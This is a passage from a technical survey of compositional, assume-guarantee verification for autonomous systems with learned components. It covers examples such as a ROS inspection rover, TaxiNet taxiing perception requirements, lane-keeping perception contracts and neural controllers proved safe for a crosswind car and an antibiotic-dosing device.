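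Some rules that researchers call circular go from one component to another and back, but they contain no loop because they start from a property of the first component that holds unconditionally. For example, suppose a planner never commands more than 15 m/s, whatever perception reports. Perception is accurate at that speed, and the planner stops for every obstacle when perception is accurate. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends this rule and the basic rule to components whose behaviour depends on unknown probabilities, such as a sensor's failure rate. Each component's proof covers a range of values, and the conclusion holds for the values that lie in both ranges.

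### Finding the assumption automatically

All these rules require someone to supply the assumption A. If A allows too much, M₁ can't ensure P, and if it allows too little, M₂ can't ensure A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider finding a suitable A the main difficulty of the method, and for a long time engineers had to do it by hand.

One solution is to compute the weakest assumption, which M₂ satisfies exactly when M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. It plays the same role as the quotient of contracts, and engineers can use it as a requirement for a component that is hard to specify directly, such as an aircraft's vision network. An algorithm can build it from M₁ and P alone when both have finitely many states. The algorithm finds every state from which M₁ could violate P without further action by the environment, then rules out any sequence of environment actions that might lead to one. The environment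 can't observe M₁'s internal actions, so the algorithm must track every state M₁ might be in. A component with 20 states has 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of possible states, although most may never arise.

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) instead learn the assumption step by step with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin developed for learning an unknown finite automaton by asking questions. L\* asks whether particular sequences of actions belong to the automaton, and from time to time it proposes a complete automaton. Here a model checker answers. For a single sequence, it checks whether M₁ could violate P in an environment that performs that sequence. For a proposed assumption A, it works through the basic rule:

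1. It checks ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. If this fails, A allows too much, and L\* uses the counterexample to tighten it.
2. It checks ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩. If this holds as well, the system satisfies P and the search is over.
3. If the second check fails, M₂ can do something that A forbids. The checker tries that behaviour with M₁. If P fails, it has found a real fault in the system. Otherwise A was too strict, and L\* loosens it.

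*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes a communication channel small enough to follow by hand. Its first component accepts an *input*, passes it on with *send*, and waits for *ack* before accepting another. Its second component waits for *send*, produces an *output*, and then performs *ack*. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. With the first component as M₁, L\* has to learn which sequences of *send*, *output* and *ack* the rest of the system may perform without violating the property.

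L\* begins with single actions. The answer for *output* is no, because an *output* at the start would come before any input, and the answer for *send* and *ack* is yes. The first assumption L\* builds therefore forbids only *output*. The first check fails on the run *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*, which contains two inputs with no output between them. The situation after a *send* therefore differs from the situation at the start, so L\* builds an assumption with two states. In the first state, *output* is forbidden and a *send* leads to the second state. In the second state, *ack* is forbidden and an *output* leads back to the first. Both checks now succeed, so the channel satisfies the property.

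This assumption is stricter than the weakest one. It forbids the sequence *send*, *send*, *output*, even though that sequence is harmless because M₁ never performs two sends without an *ack* between them. The search can stop before it reaches the weakest assumption, since any assumption that satisfies both premises is enough. For finite-state components and safety properties, Păsăreanu and colleagues show that the procedure always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

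### When decomposition costs more than it saves

Each question requires a run of the model checker, and the learned assumption may be nearly as complicated as M₂. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tested whether this effort is worthwhile. For a set of systems and properties, the study tried every way of splitting each system in two and compared the results with checking the whole system at once. It used two verification tools and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger.

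Păsăreanu and colleagues reported better results in the same year, including a case study in which decomposition was orders of magnitude more efficient. They had inspected that system and found that the assumption needed to mention only some of the actions the components shared. They later automated this step with a tool that begins with a few shared actions and adds others when a counterexample shows that they matter. The two findings are compatible, because the gains depend on a narrow interface and a good choice of which shared actions to leave out, and an arbitrary split provides neither. A team that wants only a faster proof should therefore try checking the whole system first. The other reasons for decomposition still apply, such as when a supplier keeps its source code secret or components need different verification tools.

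### Contracts for the nodes of a robot

In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework, a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write a contract in first-order logic for each node. Each contract specifies that if an input satisfies the node's assumption, the node will eventually produce an output that satisfies its guarantee. They combine the contracts using three basic rules, which cover nodes in a chain, one node that feeds several others, and several nodes that feed one. Each rule requires a proof that the sending nodes' guarantees imply the receiving nodes' assumptions. The researchers apply the rules by hand and exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle.

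The main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and heads for the exit if it finds dangerous radiation. A localisation node estimates the rover's position, a navigation node drives it and reports its arrival, and a radiation sensor node classifies readings as green, orange or red. The fourth node, the agent, decides what to do next. The agent sends commands to the navigation and sensor nodes and acts on their replies, so messages travel in a loop. The contracts contain no loop, because the navigation node assumes only that there is a single position estimate and the sensor node assumes only that the reading is not negative.

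From the contracts, Luckcuck and colleagues derived that if these two assumptions hold, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold. The agent then orders an inspection of any uninspected waypoint the rover has reached, sends it on if the radiation is low, and sends it to the exit if the radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. The evidence that each node meets its contract varies:

| Node | Method | Finding |
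|---|---|---|
| Agent | model checking | the decision program has the required properties for all 12 waypoints |
| Radiation sensor | proof by hand, on a short model of the program | readings below 120 give green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and from 250 red |
| Localisation | code review | the message format allows only one position at a time |
| Navigation | 47 simulated runs | the rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average |

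The navigation evidence is the weakest. The researchers set a tolerance of 25 cm and concluded that the node meets its contract, but in the worst run the rover stopped 43 cm from its target. They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm, which can't be right, because the best and worst results (8 cm and 43 cm) imply at least 3.7 cm. The contract specifies exact coordinates with no tolerance, so even if every run had ended within 25 cm, the tests would support a weaker guarantee than the one in the proof. Simulation could add no evidence for localisation because the simulated sensors had no noise. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a regulator might want tests on a physical robot.

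People also had to translate each contract into the language of the chosen method, and there is no proof that the two versions match, so a translation can be wrong. For example, one of the agent's properties required an inspection after the rover reached a waypoint, but the "inspect" action did not name the waypoint, so a program could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers noticed this and checked a second version that used the agent's record of what it had inspected.

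The contracts also do not imply the mission requirement that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint or gives up because of radiation. The agent's guarantee supports this requirement, but no contract guarantees that the rover will arrive at a waypoint. Navigation's contract specifies only when the node reports an arrival. If the rover got stuck behind a fallen drum, the agent could wait forever without any node breaking its contract.

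The contracts made it possible to replace a node without changing the system-level derivation. The team wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the corresponding guarantees. Someone would still have to rewrite the Dafny program as a ROS node. The researchers judged the method applicable to the systems in 20 of 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems. Another 20 papers concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of components, which the rules cannot handle.

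For a different rover, applying the rules showed that it recharges fully when it needs to, but not that it never runs out of battery. An earlier study of the same rover proved the stronger property by stating it in advance and checking whether the component contracts implied it. Deriving properties from the contracts can reveal unexpected behaviour, but a safety team usually knows which property it needs and has to check for that one explicitly.

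### Contracts between pieces of road

*Compositional and Contract-based Verification for Autonomous Driving on Road Networks* (DeCastro, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) divides the road, rather than the software, into components. It builds a library of verified models of small pieces of road, such as intersections and straight segments, and connects them with contracts. For example, a straight segment might guarantee that a car leaves it at no more than 8 m/s and within 0.3 m of the lane's centre. It can then connect to an intersection that is safe for cars entering at up to 10 m/s and within 0.5 m of the centre, because the guarantee falls within those limits.

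Four such pieces around a city block form a loop in which each relies on the one before it. The reasoning is still sound because a car crosses the pieces one after another. If the car starts in a state that its first piece allows, then by induction it enters every later piece in an allowed state.

In *Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving*, Liebenwein (2018) explains how a program generates the contracts. Reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach, identifies the conditions under which a car can cross a piece of road without hitting anything. An optimisation program then searches for traffic scenarios that would cause a collision even though the car obeys the contract. When it finds one, the analysis updates the contract to account for it, and the search begins again.

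DeCastro and colleagues used the method to certify controllers over parts of the Manhattan road network. They can reuse a verified piece wherever the same road layout occurs, and they can add a new layout without verifying the rest of the library again. The proof establishes safety for any controller that satisfies the controller contract.

The result holds for the models of the road, the car and the traffic. Liebenwein describes the guarantee as relative to probabilistic models of how other road users behave. A search for dangerous scenarios can also miss some. MIT CSAIL, the researchers' computer science laboratory, proposes the framework as a safety standard that companies and legislators could use. Before relying on it, they would need traffic data showing that real drivers behave as the models predict, and tests showing that a real car follows its controller's commands as closely as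 the proof assumes.

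## Deriving requirements for learned perception

In the braking example, the quotient limited how far a reported distance may exceed the true one, a requirement that compares two numbers. A requirement on the network itself would have to start from the camera image, but, as with recognising pedestrians, nobody can specify a correct reading in terms of pixel values. For modest-sized networks, tools can prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image leave the output nearly unchanged, but the output for that image can still be wrong.

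Engineers can derive a requirement for a perception network without analysing the camera or the network itself. The rest of the system uses only the network's readings, which are a few numbers such as a distance and an angle. From a model of the controller and the vehicle, engineers can compute which readings keep the system safe in each true state. The requirement is that the network produce one of those readings in each state, which engineers can specify without describing pixels.

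### An aircraft that follows a centreline

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers using both estimates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the conditions these estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line.

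They split the system into two subsystems. The first consists of the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, which they modelled with finitely many states. The second consists of the camera and the network, which they left unmodelled. The first subsystem passes the aircraft's true state to the second, which passes readings back.

In the coarsest model, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway, and the centre band extends 2.7 m to each side of the line. Its heading is left, straight or right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the line. This gives nine possible readings. The controller can command the aircraft to turn left, go straight or turn right. An error state represents leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

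The calculation had four steps:

1. They checked the model with perfect readings and found that it never reached the error state. A fault at this point would have been in the controller or the dynamics.
2. They then allowed any reading in any true state, as if the network could be arbitrarily wrong.
3. Working backwards from the error state, they found the readings that lead to it. The usual algorithm for weakest assumptions could also forbid changes in the true state, but a camera cannot stop an aircraft from moving. They therefore traced every error back to a reading.
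4. They removed those readings. What remained was an automaton that specifies which readings are still safe at each point.

They proved that this automaton is the weakest assumption on perception.

The automaton also yields a separate requirement for each true state. Suppose the aircraft is in the right band and heading right. The nine readings then fall into three groups, according to the controller's response:

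| Reading (band, heading) | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| left, left; left, straight; centre, left | turn right | aircraft turns too far |
| left, right; centre, straight; right, left | go straight | aircraft leaves the taxiway |
| centre, right; right, straight; right, right | turn left | aircraft straightens out |

The derived requirement accepts the three readings in the last row. Two of them are wrong but harmless, because the controller turns left just as it would with the correct reading. If the aircraft is in the right band and heading straight, six of the nine readings are acceptable, because only a right turn takes it off the taxiway.

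Engineers can test these requirements on single labelled images, without recording whole sequences. A network that meets all of them also satisfies the automaton. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggested training networks against the requirements to avoid penalising harmless errors, but they had not tried this. Their industrial partner was using the derived requirements to help specify the network.

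The automaton for the assumption on readings is small. In the coarsest model, it has 7 states, while the controller and dynamics have 99. With 101 bands and three headings, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301, and a laptop computed it in 81.5 seconds. In both cases, the assumption has as many states as there are combinations of band and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The aircraft takes up a left or right heading only by moving one band in that direction, so it can never be in the leftmost band heading right or in the rightmost band heading left. That leaves 9 − 2 = 7 combinations in the coarse model and 303 − 2 = 301 in the fine one.

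### Requirements on readings alone

The sizes above are for an assumption stated only in terms of readings. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed this version because a monitor in operation may not have access to the true state, which the network is there to estimate. They also proved that removing the true state from an assumption makes it stricter or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the aircraft is heading straight and might be in either the centre or the right band. A reading that makes the controller turn right is harmless in the centre band but takes the aircraft off the taxiway from the right band. An assumption that refers to the true state forbids this reading only in the right band, whereas one that refers only to readings must forbid it in both. If the aircraft might instead be at either edge and heading outwards, it needs a right turn at the left edge and a left turn at the right edge.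 No reading is then safe in both cases, so no assumption about readings alone can guarantee safety.

The TaxiNet model avoids this difficulty because the aircraft always starts in the centre heading straight, and each command has exactly one result. The readings determine the commands and the commands determine the true state, so a monitor can track the aircraft's position without measuring it. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could soon make the tracked position wrong. Another sensor, such as GPS, might supply the true state, and the monitor could then use the less strict assumption.

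### How often the network breaks the requirement

To find out how often TaxiNet would violate the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on 11,108 images from their industrial partner. They counted how often each reading occurred in each true state and gave the frequencies to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

In the published model code, when an aircraft is in the right band and heading right, the network reports the right band 60.2% of the time and the centre band 39.8%. It reports a right heading 51.6% of the time, straight 37.7% and left 10.7%. The model treats the two errors as independent, so both values are correct 0.602 × 0.516 = 31% of the time. Adding the two harmless readings raises the acceptable share to 74%, and the remaining 26% violate the requirement.

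PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft stays within its limits if a monitor stops it the first time perception violates the assumption. For both versions of the network tested, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the run became longer, but it grew much more slowly for the more accurate version. The basic proof rule requires perception to satisfy the assumption, and neither version does, so the safety result depends on the monitor. The probabilities show how soon the monitor is likely to stop the aircraft.

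These probabilities depend on which images are in the data. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the bright images from the dark ones and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate model, with five bands and three headings, for each kind of lighting, and calculated the probability that an unmonitored aircraft exceeds its limits during two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, with a probability of at least 0.9.

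| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of exceeding the limits |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 |
| all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. Watson and colleagues also point out that a contract specifies what perception must achieve but, unlike their probabilities, cannot quantify how safe the system is when perception doesn't achieve it.

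They also derived a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. The bound depends on a condition that limits where the aircraft may be at the start of each period. From any start that meets the condition, the probability of an error during the period must be at most ε, and an aircraft that avoids an error must meet the condition again at the end. The probability of an error in *k* periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For bright periods, they proved that these requirements hold with ε = 0.01, so the bound for ten periods is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they used ε = 0.306, so the bound for five periods is 84%. Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

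### Perception contracts

The TaxiNet method needs a finite list of states and readings, whereas perception contracts use formulas over continuous quantities such as distance and angle. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues) introduced a precursor that bounds the network's errors with simple shapes. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) then developed a general theory.

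The derivation starts with an invariant that engineers have already proved for a controller with perfect perception. An invariant here is a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies safety. A reading is acceptable in a given actual state if the controller's response to it keeps the invariant true. A perception contract is a formula that relates actual values to readings and allows only acceptable readings.

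Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the contract as a set M(*x*) of permitted readings for each true state *x*. The set must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in state *x*, every reading the network produces, under all the environmental conditions considered, lies in M(*x*).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any reading in M(*x*), the next state satisfies the invariant.

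The set must therefore contain all the network's errors and exclude every dangerous reading. If the network ever produces a dangerous reading, no set can meet both conditions. If a set meets both and the model of the vehicle and its surroundings covers their real behaviour, safety follows by induction over steps.

Astorga and colleagues learned such contracts for a lane-keeping car that uses a network called LaneNet. They generated 24,144 simulated images on three types of road, by day and at dawn, and recorded the true position and the network's reading for each. They divided the true positions and headings into 40 regions and searched for a contract in each. A learning program built a decision tree that allowed all the acceptable readings in the data. A solver then looked for a dangerous reading that the tree would also allow. Whenever the solver found one, the program added it to the data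 and built a new tree.

One of the resulting contracts covers cars 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centreline and heading slightly towards it. Let *y* and *θ* be the car's true position and heading, and *d* and *ψ* the network's readings, which have the opposite sign, so that a perfect reading has *d* = −*y* and *ψ* = −*θ*. The contract is:

- If *y* + *θ* + *d* + *ψ* ≥ 0.163, then *y* + *θ* − *ψ* must be at least 0.859 and *y* + *θ* + *d* + *ψ* must be below 0.415.
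- Otherwise, *θ* + *ψ* must be below 0.132.

For a car 1.0 m left of the line with a heading of −0.12 radians, which the network estimates correctly, a distance reading of 1.3 m satisfies the contract because the first sum is −0.3 and *θ* + *ψ* is 0. A reading of 0.7 m breaks the contract because the first sum is 0.3 but *y* + *θ* − *ψ* is only 0.76. Yet under the controller's published formula, the car would still move towards the line after this second reading. Unlike a weakest assumption, a perception contract may reject harmless readings, as long as it rejects all the dangerous ones.

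The choice of invariant also affects which readings are acceptable. The original invariant required the car to get closer to the centreline and better aligned with it at every step. When the car is almost on the line, a tiny error in a reading can place it on the wrong side, and the controller then steers away from the line. Astorga and colleagues therefore relaxed the invariant near the line. Every reading in the data was then acceptable in 30 of the 40 regions. The data for the other ten contained dangerous readings, for example when the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards. The contracts for these ten allow only the acceptable readings, so the network is known to violate them.

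A contract can also reveal an error before it causes harm. In one simulated case, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detected only two and placed the car in the left one, so the controller did not steer right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speeds. The contract covers all the speeds in the model, so it rejects the reading even at low speed.

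In 800 further simulated drives, the contracts correctly classified readings as acceptable or dangerous, judged by their actual effect on the invariant, in 99.9% of cases in the 30 safe regions and 88.6% in the other ten. These figures do not measure how often the network satisfies its contract.

Astorga and colleagues state that conformance can never be formally proved, because nobody can model the real environment and its images precisely enough. They also acknowledge that some of their correctness results are not proofs. When the solver returned only spurious counterexamples, meaning pairs that the contract in fact excluded, they treated the contract as safe.

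Later work uses perception contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and identifies conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, add a stability requirement, so the vehicle must converge on its target as well as avoid unsafe states. They use these contracts to work out the operational design domain of an automated landing system, including the range of lighting in which it remains stable.

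### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A perception contract refers to the true state, so software cannot check it directly during operation. Miao and colleagues therefore invert it. For each reading, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. If the network reports 30 m to the car ahead and the estimated set contains true distances from 22 to 33 m, the controller responds as if the distance were 22 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned inverse contracts for control.

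Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if, in addition, the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, and chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* tested its method on simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real perception networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8%. In the remaining 12, the estimated set of states at some point failed to contain the true state. In separate test data,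 the set contained the true state for 91.2% of readings, so the safety proof did not cover about one reading in eleven. The paper is dated 2026, but an anonymous draft was already online in 2024, so the experiments are older than the date suggests.

### Coarse models, unfamiliar images and missing proofs

A derived requirement is only as good as the vehicle model it is derived from. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft with a "straight" heading stays in its band as long as the controller tells it to go straight, even though "straight" includes headings up to 11.66 degrees to the right. A real aircraft that starts 2.7 m right of the centreline and holds a heading of 10 degrees to the right reaches the 8 m limit after (8 − 2.7) / sin 10° ≈ 31 m. The derived requirement for this state accepts the reading "centre, straight", which makes the controller go straight and could therefore take a real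 aircraft off the taxiway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed this model of the dynamics rather than deriving it from the aircraft's equations of motion. Narrowing the bands does not solve the problem, because the study used the same three heading ranges throughout. A sound model must include every movement that a real aircraft in a given band and heading range could make, so fewer readings would be acceptable. Watson and colleagues note a related limitation of their own models, in which they assume that the network makes each error equally often throughout a band and heading range.

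Another approach keeps the model of the vehicle's motion continuous and measures the network's errors, using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error bounds from data. If engineers sort 99 measured errors from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th, provided it comes from the same source as the others. The bound isn't based on which errors the system can tolerate, so engineers must then check whether the vehicle is safe with errors of that size. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the taxiing problem and sets aside 15% of its images to calibrate the network.

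A single bound on perception error for all states can be far too loose, because perception is often worse in some places than in others. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculate a separate bound for each region and use the bounds in a reachability analysis. They studied a one-tenth-scale racing car that corners using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. With their best-performing set of nine regions, they showed with 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls. The perception errors remained within the bounds on 97.5% of 2,000 test runs. The analysis covered only 50 time steps, or five seconds of driving, and took 212 hours.

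These results apply only to images like those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a guarantee still holds in a new environment. Its model gives a range for each error probability instead of a single value, and a model checker calculates the lowest probability of safety within those ranges. The method then uses data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the ranges. The result combines the two probabilities, as in "with 90% confidence, the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.98".

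Suppose the model assumes that a network is correct 90% to 96% of the time in a certain state. If engineers have no prior view of the network's accuracy at a new airport, and it reads 188 of 200 images from there correctly, the probability that its true accuracy lies in this range is about 90%. If it reads only 170 correctly, the probability is about 1%, and the original guarantee provides almost no information about the new airport.

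Even with representative images, engineers usually test a derived requirement rather than prove it. Suppose a network had met its requirement on all 11,108 TaxiNet images. If the images were independent and typical of operation, this would show with 95% confidence that the network violates the requirement on at most about one reading in 3,700 (3 / 11,108). At ten readings a second, that still allows a violation every six minutes on average. Not every violation would cause an accident, but the safety proof does not cover what happens after a violation.

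Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, treat contracts for learned components as records of assumptions and intended properties, not as guarantees in themselves. They recommend that a perception component also report its uncertainty and the conditions in which its readings are reliable. When those conditions do not hold, it should report "unknown" so that the rest of the system does not rely on an unreliable reading.

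## Verifying a neural controller inside a larger proof

A controller often reads only a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, so engineers can specify exactly what it must do even when it is a neural network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the safety proof for such a system into two statements:

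- ψ(N): the network N meets a specification ψ.
- ∀*f*. ψ(*f*) ⇒ Φ(W(S(*f*))): if any controller *f* meets ψ, the system has the safety property Φ. Here S is the conventional software around the controller and W is a model of the physical world.

This is the basic assume-guarantee rule with ψ as the assumption. A neural network solver, which checks inequalities about a trained network, proves the first statement. People prove the second in a proof assistant, which checks every step of the proof.

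Solvers have verified networks with up to millions of neurons, but they do not prove that a system stays safe forever. Proof assistants can prove this by induction, but they have been limited to much smaller networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

### A car in a crosswind

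The main example adapts a problem from *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (1990). In that paper, Boyer, Green and Moore proved that a hand-written program keeps a vehicle within three units of its course in a variable crosswind, and returns it to the course if the wind holds steady for four sampling intervals. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network, made the sensor inaccurate and proved a version of the first result.

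The car drives along a straight road 6 m wide, so the edges are 3 m from the centreline. It starts on the centreline with no wind, no sideways velocity and a sensor reading of 0. At each step:

1. The wind speed changes by *d*, which is at most 1 in either direction.
2. The car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed.
3. The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
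4. The controller receives the new reading *x* and the previous reading *y*, and changes the sideways velocity by *c*(*x*, *y*).

Neither the wind speed nor the car's velocity has an upper limit, and the controller measures neither of them. The proof works because both cancel out. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be three successive positions. In the first step the car moves by *p*₁ − *p*₀, which is its velocity plus the wind speed. In the second step the velocity has changed by *c* and the wind by *d*, so the car moves by *p*₁ − *p*₀ + *c* + *d*. Therefore

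*p*₂ = 2*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *c*(*x*, *y*) + *d*

The readings are *x* = *p*₁ + *e*₁ and *y* = *p*₀ + *e*₀, where *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the sensor errors. Substituting them removes the true positions as well:

*p*₂ = [*c*(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*] − 2*e*₁ + *e*₀ + *d*

The last three terms add up to at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 m, which leaves 1.25 m for the expression in brackets. The specification ψ therefore requires |*c*(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

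Suppose the previous reading was 0.4 m and the new one is 1.0 m. The car has apparently drifted 0.6 m, and if nothing changed it would reach 1.6 m at the next step. Changing the velocity by *y* − 2*x* = −1.6 would bring it back to the centreline. The specification allows any change between −2.85 and −0.35.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The first position is 0 and the second is at most 1 m from the centreline. If two successive positions are within 3 m of the centreline, their readings are within 3.25 m, so the specification applies and the next position is also within 3 m. The car therefore never leaves the road. This result depends on the starting state, because a car that began on the centreline with a sideways velocity of 5 m per step would be off the road one step later, whatever the controller did.

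The same sum shows that a larger sensor error leaves less room for error in the network. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.4 m, the wind and the sensor would use up 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 m, and the network would have to stay within 0.8 m instead of 1.25 m. It would also have to do so for readings up to 3.4 m.

Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy. In the model, the car is a point, so a car 1.8 m wide could have its centre 2.9 m from the centreline, with two wheels off the road, and still satisfy the theorem. The model also doesn't limit how sharply the car can steer. If the readings jump from −3.25 to 3.25, the specification requires the sideways velocity to change by more than 8.5 m per step, which a real car might not manage.

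### What the solver checks

The solver searches for a pair of readings for which the network breaks the specification. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, shows the two searches for the crosswind network. One is for readings that make the bracketed expression −1.25 or less, and the other is for readings that make it 1.25 or more. If neither has a solution, the network meets the specification.

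These searches are hard to read because the software rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 m to the range 0 to 1 before the network uses it. For example, 3.25 m becomes (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625. In the rescaled units, the first search contains the condition 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y*₀ ≤ 2.75, which few readers would recognise as a statement about a 6 m road. Engineers have usually written the specification separately for training, the solver and the proof assistant, and checked by eye that the three versions agree. The rover study had the same weakness where people translated contracts by hand.

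Daggitt and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language that lets engineers write the specification once, in metres. Its compiler translates the specification into searches for the solver and a version for the proof assistant. It also produces a training penalty, because networks trained only on data often fail such specifications. The penalty makes a network more likely to meet the specification but does not ensure it, so the solver still has to check the trained network.

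Many networks consist of ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a solver fixes which of the two cases applies at each node, the network becomes a linear formula that the solver can check exactly. But 20 nodes have about a million combinations of cases, so solvers need ways to rule out many combinations at once. Given enough time, a complete solver such as Marabou, which Vehicle uses, finds either a proof or a real counterexample.

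Faster solvers calculate a range of possible values for each node, which can make them report a violation that cannot happen. For example, if two nodes always output the same value as each other, between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but a calculation using only the two ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, chose Marabou partly because range-based solvers could not then handle a condition that links a network's inputs to its outputs, as the crosswind specification does. Their network had three layers and over 20,000 nodes, which they acknowledge is far more than the task needs.

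A counterexample is useful because engineers can replay it. Imandra, which makes a commercial proof assistant of the same name, gives an example using the original crosswind problem and a deliberately flawed hand-written controller. The tool finds a counterexample in which three successive increases in the wind push the vehicle off course.

### Why not calculate every reachable state?

Reachability analysis can handle the network and the car together, without first finding a specification for the network. But it works forward one step at a time, so its guarantee usually covers only a fixed number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues report that this number rarely exceeds a few hundred. At one step per second, 300 steps cover five minutes of driving.

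More computing time would not solve the problem for the crosswind car. After *n* steps the wind speed can be anywhere between −*n* and *n*, and the car's velocity must nearly cancel it. An analysis that keeps a separate range for each quantity cannot represent this relationship, so the range of positions it computes soon extends beyond the road. The inductive proof needs neither range because it uses only the sum of the two speeds, which is the distance between two positions.

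The inductive proof requires someone to find ψ. In the crosswind example this takes a few lines of algebra, but a system with more complicated physics needs an expert who understands both the system and what a solver can check.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues also applied the split to a continuous system, a model of a medical device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes as input the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the patient receives.

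The proof uses a standard model in which the concentration from a single dose rises to one peak and then decays. The device must wait at least as long between doses as a dose takes to peak. Every earlier dose has therefore already peaked when the device gives a new one, so the total concentration afterwards cannot exceed the current concentration plus the new dose's peak. The network's specification is that this sum must not exceed the limit. An induction over doses proves that meeting this specification keeps the concentration within the limit.

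In the published example, the limit is 30, and a dose of size *D* raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × *D*. A patient whose concentration is 20 can therefore receive a dose of up to about 240. The effect of each dose peaks after 0.25 time units, and the device gives a dose every 2 time units.

The formula for the peak contains a logarithm and exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. Daggitt and colleagues gave Marabou rounded upper and lower bounds for the exponentials and proved in the proof assistant Rocq that the bounds are correct. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for all time.

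The Rocq proof covers any patient whose body absorbs and eliminates the drug at positive, unequal rates, but the solver's result holds only for one pair of rates, so a patient with different rates needs a new solver run. The theorem also doesn't show that the treatment works, since a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The researchers trained a small network on the specification to show that some network could meet it.

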